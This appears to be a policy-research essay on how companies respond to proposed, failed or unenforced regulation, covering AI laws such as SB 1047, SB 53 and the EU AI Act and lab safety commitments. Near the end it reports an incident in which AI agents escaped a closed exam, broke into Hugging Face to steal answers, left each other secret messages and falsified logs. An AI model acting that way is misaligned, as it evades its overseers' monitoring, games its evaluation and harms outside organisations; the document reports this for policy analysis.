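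In a later version of the study, which covers almost 43,000 proposals, Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira (2024) found that agencies took 21 months on average to finish a rule and 41 months to abandon one. Because proposals that fail stay pending longer, about half of those pending on any given day will fail if agencies start proposals at a steady rate, even though only a third of all proposals do. In an average quarter, 37 proposals were pending on a typical topic, and agencies had not yet published a draft of 17 of them, leaving firms no text to prepare for in those cases.

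### What pending rules cost

To find out whether pending rules affect companies, Chang and colleagues had to estimate which proposals mattered to which company. They used a program that groups words which often appear together to sort the proposals into 100 topics, such as securities or fisheries. They then applied the same topics to the transcripts of each company's calls with investors. A company's exposure is the sum, over all topics, of:

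share of the company's call spent on the topic × number of pending proposals on the topic

Suppose a bank spends 70 percent of its earnings call on lending and 30 percent on securities. If agencies have 40 pending proposals on lending and 20 on securities, the bank's exposure is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34. Exposure rises when agencies propose more rules on lending, or when lending becomes a larger part of the bank's business.

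Companies with more exposure to proposed rules had higher costs and lower profits. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with increases of 0.31 percent of assets in the cost of goods sold and 0.10 percent in overheads, and a fall of about 0.1 percent in net income. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is roughly $3.1 million more in production costs, $1 million more in overheads and $1 million less in profit. The effect on profit was as large as that of rules already in force. Smaller companies' costs rose more, probably because large companies can assign new proposals to compliance staff they already employ.

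Capital investment also fell, as expected if waiting has option value. Almost all of the fall came from proposals on subjects the agency rarely dealt with. The outcome and content of such proposals are harder to guess, and many AI proposals are of this kind.

Chang and colleagues argue that these effects do not depend on whether an agency finishes the rule. A company decides what to spend while the proposal is pending and its outcome is unknown. If the agency later drops the proposal, the company has still paid its lawyers and delayed its project.

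The effect of a proposal depends heavily on whether companies expect it to become final, though. Chang and colleagues estimated each proposal's chance of becoming final from the length of its text, the agency, the year and the rule's importance. The half with the better chances had more than twice the average effect on costs and profits, while the other half had almost none. A failed proposal can therefore be expensive if companies expected it to succeed, but they seem to ignore one that looks very unlikely to succeed from the start.

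The study can't fully separate the effects of pending rules from those of a company's other troubles. A struggling company may face rising costs and attract regulators' attention at the same time. Comparing each company with itself over time, and with others in its industry, removes much, but not all, of this problem. The data also cover only companies that hold calls with investors, which leaves out most AI start-ups.

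### Lobbying and changing the business

The evidence on whether companies respond to proposed rules by lobbying is inconsistent. In the 2023 version of their study, Chang and colleagues reported that companies more exposed to such rules spent more on lobbying. In the 2024 version, exposure did not change whether a company lobbied, and those that did lobby spent about $100,000 a year less for each standard deviation of exposure. Perhaps lobbying becomes less worthwhile when a company would have to influence many rules at once. Because the spending result reversed between versions, it is a poor basis for any prediction about AI companies.

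Basel III is an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, and regulators spent years writing it. *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation* (Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues, 2023) found that affected banks responded before the rules were final. They first lobbied against the rules and made strategic changes to their financial reporting, then later changed their business models in ways that reduced their exposure.

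This order makes sense if banks were unsure what the final rules would contain, because a bank can stop lobbying at any time but can't easily rebuild a business line it has closed. An AI company in the same position would probably argue about a proposal's definitions long before it withdrew a product. A researcher who looked only at products would therefore miss the early response, and one who started measuring once the rule was final would miss even more.

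However, Basel III did become final, and banks had good reason to expect it would. The study is better evidence of how companies behave while a rule is pending than of what they do after a proposal fails.

### Buying before the rule starts

Some companies respond to a coming rule by doing more of what it will make expensive. In *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017) studied the pollution standards that the EPA applied to new heavy trucks in 2007. The standards made new trucks more expensive but did not cover trucks already on the road, so a haulage company could avoid the extra cost by buying early.

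Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins used monthly sales from 1991 to 2015 to estimate how many trucks Americans would normally have bought, given oil prices, the economy and the time of year. Actual sales were several thousand trucks a month higher just before the standards took effect, and lower by about the same amount just afterwards. Companies had mostly bought trucks earlier rather than bought more overall.

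Some of the early purchases helped air quality by replacing the oldest and dirtiest trucks. But the early purchases also put more trucks on the road that didn't meet the new standard, and those trucks would still have been there if the EPA had cancelled the standards at the last minute.

AI companies have the same incentive whenever a proposed rule would exempt what they already own or sell. A developer, for example, may hurry to release a model before the rule takes effect. A proposal can therefore cause a rush of the activity it is meant to limit, even if it never becomes law. A rule that covers old and new equipment alike gives companies no such reason to hurry.

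### Disclosure under the Clean Power Plan

The Clean Power Plan is a closer example of a rule that fails. The EPA proposed it in June 2014 to limit carbon dioxide from power plants and issued the final text in August 2015. Court challenges and a change of government then kept it from taking effect.

Lily Hsueh, a public policy researcher, studied whether the plan had changed companies' behaviour anyway and describes the results in The Regulatory Review's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action*. Her data cover the world's 500 largest companies by revenue from 2011 to 2015 and their scores for voluntarily disclosing their carbon emissions. American and foreign companies had similar average scores until 2013, but the American scores rose more sharply in 2014. After the plan's introduction, American companies with a manager responsible for climate change were about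 twice as likely to disclose. Among companies that disclosed, those with such a manager scored almost 14 points higher, out of 100.

Market trends are the main rival explanation. American power companies were replacing coal with cheap natural gas, and by 2019 the industry had cut its emissions by about as much as the plan had required by 2030, although the plan never took effect. Crediting the plan with the whole reduction would be a serious mistake.

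Cheap gas is a less convincing explanation for the rise in disclosure, because American gas prices had fallen sharply by 2012 and were higher in 2014, when disclosure jumped. Pressure from international investors doesn't explain the gap well either, because it affected foreign companies too. But Hsueh's comparison can't rule out other changes specific to the United States, such as growing political attention to climate change. Companies that employed a climate manager may also have intended to disclose more even without the plan.

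The plan probably contributed to the rise in disclosure, but it is hard to estimate by how much. The data end in 2015, before anyone knew the plan would fail, so they can't show whether companies kept disclosing afterwards. Disclosure also costs much less than closing a coal plant. Most of the companies in the sample did not run power plants and would have had no duties under the plan, which suggests they were responding to a general expectation of stricter climate policy rather than preparing to comply with this rule.

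### Acting first to prevent a law

A company may also act voluntarily because it hopes to make a law unnecessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a three-stage game. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then sees the cuts and decides whether to pay the cost of organizing and lobbying for a stricter law. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

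Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to the public, but campaigning for it would cost $4 million, leaving a gain of $6 million. If the industry voluntarily makes changes worth $7 million to the public, the law would add only $3 million, which doesn't justify a $4 million campaign. The public is $1 million better off than if it had campaigned. The industry is better off too, provided its voluntary changes cost less than complying with the law and fighting the campaign.

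The strategy works only when the threat of a law is moderately strong. If a campaign cost $12 million, nobody would start one, and the industry could safely do nothing. If a campaign cost $500,000, the industry would have to offer changes worth at least $9.5 million to prevent one, and might prefer to risk the law passing.

As evidence, Maxwell and colleagues used American releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and the researchers used this membership to measure the threat of regulation. But the federal government also started publishing data on companies' toxic releases in 1987. Conservation groups can embarrass a polluter in front of its customers and neighbours, so the companies might have cut their releases without expecting any law.

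The model also assumes that companies can't reverse their voluntary cuts, for instance because the cuts are built into their factories, and that the public can judge what the cuts are worth. Neither assumption fits AI well. A developer can quickly rewrite its testing policy, and few people outside the company know how much safer a given test makes an AI system.

People may settle for voluntary programmes that do too little. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. An AI company that wants to avoid a law therefore has reason to persuade its competitors to sign the same commitments, and lawmakers have reason to check what those commitments require before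 dropping a bill.

### Threats by regulators

Regulators sometimes make threats deliberately, without proposing a rule. An official can use a speech, warning letter or private meeting to tell companies what the agency wants and hint at what will happen if they refuse. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended this practice for fast-changing industries. When the facts are unclear, a formal rule may fix a bad guess in law for years, while doing nothing leaves the public without a say as the industry takes shape. A threat is quick to make and, in Wu's view, easy to withdraw.

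Wu's main example is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies. Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including their customers' freedom to use the applications they chose, though no rule required this. When Madison River, a small telephone company, was accused of blocking internet calls, the FCC opened an investigation. In less than a month, the company agreed to stop and pay $15,000.

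Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, objected that threats let officials escape the checks on ordinary rules. The public can't comment on a threat, and a company can rarely challenge one in court because the agency has taken no final action. When companies sued over warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration, the agency argued that it was too early for a court to hear the dispute. Madison River never admitted breaking any law, and in 2010 a court held that the FCC lacked the authority to act against another provider, Comcast, under a similar policy.

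Brito also thought that Wu had overlooked other options. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start making a rule and stop if it turns out to be unnecessary. Companies start spending money once an agency proposes a rule, but the proposal at least lets them see what the agency has in mind and object.

Wu also played down the harm threats can do, on the grounds that companies can ignore them. Brito replies persuasively that a threat companies could safely ignore would not change their behaviour, so if threats work, mistaken ones do harm. Wu is right that rules for a new technology can go out of date quickly, but that is a better argument for public, specific threats that lapse or become proposals within a set time than for private letters.

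### What managers say they would do

The most direct evidence on AI comes from a survey experiment that tested how American managers reacted to news of possible regulation. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, recruited managers online in August 2019. After excluding careless respondents, their final sample was 1,245 managers at businesses with at least 50 employees in health care, retail and wholesale, or transport.

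The researchers randomly divided the managers into five groups of roughly equal size. Everyone read a short paragraph about the growth of AI. The control group then read about general concerns such as bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of law. The other four groups each read about one kind of regulation: a bill in Congress called the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the plans of their own industry's regulator, existing laws that already applied to AI, or California's new privacy law. All the managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the next year, how they would divide an AI budget, and how important they considered various ethical issues.

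| What the managers read about | Planned use of AI | Issues they rated as more important |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Fell by about 16% | Safety |
| Their industry's regulator | No clear change | Safety, bias, transparency |
| Existing laws | Fell by at least as much as for the Act | Safety, privacy |
| California's privacy law | Fell, but clearly only after adjusting for differences between managers | Safety, privacy |

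The 16 percent fall amounts to about half a business process, from an average of 3.4. Managers who read about the Act also moved about 3 percentage points of their AI budget into developing a strategy. Across the groups that read about regulation, the money for strategy came mainly from the budgets for training employees and buying AI software. The fall in planned use was larger at small companies. Reminding managers of laws already in force reduced their planned use of AI as much as describing a new bill did, so they may have been reacting largely to the thought of being sued rather than to the prospect of new duties.

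*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, reports the same trade-off between more attention to ethical issues and less willingness to adopt AI. In a Brookings summary of the research, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers note that the increases in attention were not statistically significant in every case, and stress that they measured managers' intentions, not their actions.

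That limit is serious because the managers took only about seven minutes on average to complete the survey, and calling safety "very important" committed them to nothing. The budget question is more informative, because managers had to take money from one use to give it to another. But a larger budget for AI strategy doesn't necessarily mean more money for safety, and nobody checked a year later whether the managers had spent the money as they said they would.

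The experiment is also a poor guide to proposals that look likely to fail. The researchers told managers that most of the new regulation, including the Act, would take effect in 2020, so that everyone would have the same date in mind. Congress never passed the Act. Managers who knew how uncertain its prospects were might have reacted less, as companies did to the unlikely proposals in *Follow the Pipeline*. The managers were also deciding whether to use AI in hospitals, shops and transport companies, three years before ChatGPT, so we can learn little from their answers about the companies that build the models.

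### AI proposals that stalled or died

None of this research tracked how companies responded to a particular failed AI proposal, though many such proposals could be studied. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and a federal plan to make developers report on their models both concerned safety practices at AI laboratories. The five proposals below had wider or different targets. Their histories are well known, but their effects on companies are mostly unmeasured.

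In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The comment period closed that April, and the proposal stalled. It rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump revoked the more recent one in January 2025, which weakened the basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks rested on an order he had signed himself in 2021.

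If cloud companies tightened identity checks on foreign customers first, that would be better evidence that the proposal had worked than stricter checks in general, because fraud and sanctions law already give these companies reasons to know their customers. The data would have to come from before November 2026, when BIS's rule on remote access gave data centres a separate reason to find out whether a customer has a Chinese parent.

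The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October.

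Companies that expected the proposed directive to pass had a reason to keep better records of how they built and tested their systems. They had the same reason under the AI Act and under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. So even a clear improvement in record-keeping would be hard to attribute to the failed proposal.

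The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. The bill would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue for the worst offences. It lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the session of Parliament.

Of the five cases, only Canada has a visible company response closely tied to the proposal. In September 2023 the government published a voluntary code for developers and managers of advanced generative AI, intended to fill the gap until the Act came into force. Signatories included the Canadian AI developer Cohere and the telecommunications company Telus. Shopify's chief executive publicly refused to sign, complaining that Canada needed builders more than referees.

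The signatures fit the theory that companies accept voluntary limits when they expect a law, although the government wanted the code to prepare for the Act rather than replace it. Signing doesn't show that a company changed how it tested or monitored its systems, since some signatories may already have been doing what the code described.

On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The advisory was not a new regulation, but a minister presented it as a sign of the rules to come, which makes it very close to the kind of threat Wu defended. After protests from start-ups and investors, the ministry replaced it on 15 March with an advisory that dropped the need for permission but still asked for labels on unreliable output.

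The government withdrew the threat quickly, as Wu would have hoped, but its legal basis was unclear from the start, which was Brito's worry. Google had said in December 2023 that it would restrict election answers ahead of votes in 2024. On 12 March, between the two versions of the advisory, it announced that its Gemini chatbot would restrict answers about India's coming election. The announcement looks like a response to the advisory, especially since the government had recently complained about Gemini's answer to a question about the prime minister. Given the December statement, however, the advisory can at most have affected the timing or strictness of the Indian restrictions.

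In July 2024 the UK's new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the companies developing the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill, so companies had no definitions, thresholds or penalties to plan around. They had less to prepare for than the Canadian firms, which could read a draft law.

The leading developers signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months before the government's promise, so the promise cannot have caused those commitments. The expectation of a law might still have contributed, because Labour was well ahead in the polls and had been talking about binding rules for AI developers since early that year.

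## Safety practice at AI laboratories without an enforced rule

The leading AI developers tested their models for dangerous abilities, and published some of the results, before any law required it. If they did this because they expected laws to follow, their efforts should have weakened as rules failed or went unenforced, especially while rivals were racing to release better models. But employees, customers and accidents may put more pressure on a laboratory than legislators do.

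Since 2023, AI laboratories have faced a US federal reporting duty that a new president cancelled, a California bill that the governor vetoed, and EU duties that applied for a year before the European Commission could fine anyone.

### A threshold that outlived its rules

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests to the federal government. The threshold was about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so the requirement applied only to the next generation of models. The number of operations is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it before it knows what the model can do.

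In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made the reports required by the October 2023 executive order on AI quarterly. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies would have had to file them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finished the rule. The order's effect on testing is unknown and would be hard to work out now, because several of the same companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models.

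The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reused the threshold of 10^26 operations in the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. State senator Scott Wiener also reused it in SB 1047, a California bill covering models that crossed the threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill would mainly have required developers to determine whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a way to shut the model down.

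Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which keeps the threshold he had criticized but leaves out the SB 1047 duties that would have cost developers most. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier draft set the cutoff at $100 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

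| | 2023 order and 2024 proposal | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (since January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 | 10^26, plus training cost | 10^26, plus revenue for most duties | 10^26, plus revenue |
| Published safety plan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | No | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
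| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |

New York's RAISE Act covers the same companies. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025 that banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The amended law also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator and requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners. The state will therefore know which companies the law covers, whereas New York City does not know which companies its hiring law covers.

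Illinois has since passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules and concludes that the heaviest approaches failed and more moderate ones became law. A threshold and the idea of a published safety plan survived from the failed rules. Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to undergo independent audits, as SB 1047 would have.

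### Trust without much verification

Between the two California bills, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. As Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims.

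SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Legislators also weakened the whistleblower channel. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

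Penalties under California's SB 53 are small for the companies that its main duties cover. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For the smallest of these companies, with $500 million in annual revenue, one maximum fine would equal 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

### The EU's year without fines

The EU's grace period for general-purpose models, from August 2025 to August 2026, is the closest thing to a test of whether laboratories follow a rule when nobody can punish them for breaking it. The strictest duties apply to models that the AI Act presumes to carry "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must assess and reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

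In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies could follow to show they complied. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sends the Commission a report on each model before releasing it. A company that refused to sign had the same legal duties but had to show compliance in its own way.

| Company | Code of practice | Examples of what it published during the grace period |
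| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Signed | Safety reports on new Claude models; a new scaling policy |
| Google | Signed | An updated safety framework; a risk report on Gemini 3 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Safety reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Its first full risk framework; a report on Grok 4 |
| Meta | Refused | An updated safety framework with its Muse Spark model |

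Amazon, Microsoft and France's Mistral also signed the code. Meta did not, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Yet Meta published a new framework in April 2026, so signing is a poor predictor of whether a company published anything. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been issuing safety reports for years before the duties applied.

xAI is the best candidate for a company that changed because of the rule. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, having already missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework. It signed the code's safety chapter at the end of July, the duties started on 2 August, and it published both documents later that month. But safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticized xAI in July for releasing Grok 4 with so little documentation. The timing fits embarrassment as well as it fits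 the law.

The code also covers more than public documents. The fullest reports go to the Commission, and outsiders can't tell whether a company sent them or how good they were. This is the same null compliance problem, except that the Commission can see what was sent.

After AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations in the summer of 2026, both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

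By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The end of the grace period therefore changed what the regulator did within about ten weeks. It is not yet clear whether it changed what the laboratories do, and the break-ins would have drawn the Commission's attention even without new powers.

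Any EU case against OpenAI will face two legal difficulties. First, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July, before the grace period ended. The EU would have an easier case over failures that continued after 2 August. Second, the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release. Stanciuc reports that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though legal experts have questioned this. If the experts are right, the Act's duties never covered the work that went wrong, and earlier fines would not have helped.

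### The first alleged breach of SB 53

SB 53, which California could enforce from January 2026, makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. In February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires special safeguards for such models, intended to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

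OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It said it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute measures. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

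The dispute exposes a weakness in a law that relies on companies' own promises. A vague framework is harder for the attorney general to enforce than a precise one because it leaves the developer room to argue. A developer can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes any important change and the reason for it within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought this flexibility made the alleged breach more embarrassing, because a company could comply simply by choosing a plan and being honest about it.

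The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and has not publicly brought a case over the model. Outsiders cannot tell whether it accepted OpenAI's reading, found the evidence too weak or never investigated.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity exam that OpenAI had set inside a closed system escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reports.

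A state official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The first three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury after a company loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

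OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks much like the fourth kind. The exam was meant to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. But under SB 53, "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and stealing exam answers may not pose a risk on that scale. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable under the California, New York and Illinois laws.

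Wiener argues, with good reason, that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this increased the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required yearly audits from 2026. Instead, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated on terms that OpenAI set. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess whether its safeguards or response were adequate.

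At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first annual reports under the law are not due until January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, then sued in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

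Breaking a published safety policy and making misleading safety claims are close to what SB 53 prohibits. Yet the heading of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over conduct that violates another statute, so SB 53 could still enter the case. The older laws have one advantage for the state, because a court that finds a public nuisance can order a company to end it. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

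Other authorities also used general powers. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint demand from 15 states on 3 August, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. Neither Iowa nor Alabama has a law like SB 53. A laboratory that looked only at AI statutes would therefore have underestimated its legal risk, as would a company in Illinois that watched only the regulator.

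### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies have loosened some of their own rules, and two have said that competition was a reason or could become one. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required safeguards for each level of dangerous ability, and the company promised to pause training if a model's abilities advanced faster than the safeguards.

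Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise in its original form. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It would still delay development in narrower circumstances, such as if it led its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. In exchange, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review of some of them.

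Anthropic said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation. It had hoped its policy would encourage governments to adopt similar rules, but the federal government had not done so. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

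Anthropic's change to its voluntary policy is the most direct evidence that missing rules weaken safety commitments, because the company gave their absence as a reason. That is still the company's own account, and blaming politics is more comfortable than admitting that a pause would have cost too much. SB 53 was already in force, but it could not have prevented the change because it requires developers to publish and follow a plan without specifying what the plan must contain. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so it could loosen the voluntary policy without necessarily changing those duties.

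Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has said that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

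Those conditions matter, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. If several laboratories adopt such clauses, one careless release could give all of them a reason to lower their standards. A binding rule for every developer would remove that reason. Anthropic included a similar clause in October 2024, before President Trump won the election and revoked the federal reporting order, so the retreat from federal regulation can't fully explain these clauses.

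### Late reports and poor scores

Some companies also published safety reports late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment made at the 2024 Seoul summit, but Google said it was honouring its commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

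The end of the federal reporting duty may not have caused these lapses, though they came within months of it. The 2023 order had required reports to the government, not to the public, and faster release schedules explain the delays at least as well.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored how well the 16 signatories had kept the commitments first announced in July 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only slightly above half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, however, and a company with excellent security might sensibly say little about it, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that a company neglected security.

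At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. That promise is hard to reconcile with clauses that depend on what competitors do. Twelve companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so much of the shortfall came from steps that at least one competitor had already taken.

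Both studies grade documents, so a company with a well-written framework can score well even if its testing is careless. California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI, the top scorer in the White House study, of careless testing. Neither study compares companies under a binding rule with companies under a voluntary one, so neither can show how much the lack of penalties weakens safety practice.

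### The White House accord

The newest federal commitments are also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Duball describes it as a self-regulatory safety framework in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

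SB 1047 included a duty to undergo outside audits and SB 53 did not, so the accord brings back by agreement something that California had declined to require. The companies must hire their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired in December will not yet know what standard to apply. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, they will recreate the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

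The companies might also have accepted the accord to avoid stricter rules, consistent with the theory that companies regulate themselves to prevent a law. All six had reason to want a federal agreement that autumn, when several states were investigating OpenAI and Congress was debating new rules. Whether the accord changes testing will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

### Rules, rivals and accidents

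Most of the evidence that rules influence developers concerns publication. xAI produced its framework soon after the EU's duties began, and Anthropic wrote a new compliance document for SB 53. Slowing down the development of a model is a greater burden on a developer than publishing a document, and the clearest example of a slowdown followed an accident.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold after smaller-scale work resumed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company also paused some internal work on an upcoming model called Astra until it had stronger security controls. Neither SB 53 nor any federal rule required these steps.

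OpenAI's slowdown had several possible causes besides the accident. By the time the company announced it, 15 states had demanded answers and the EU's power to issue fines had taken effect. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to reassure investors. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for a way to slow development. All of this happened within a few weeks, so nobody can separate the effect of fear of new rules from the effects of alarm at the attack or pressure from staff. There is even less public evidence about customers' influence.

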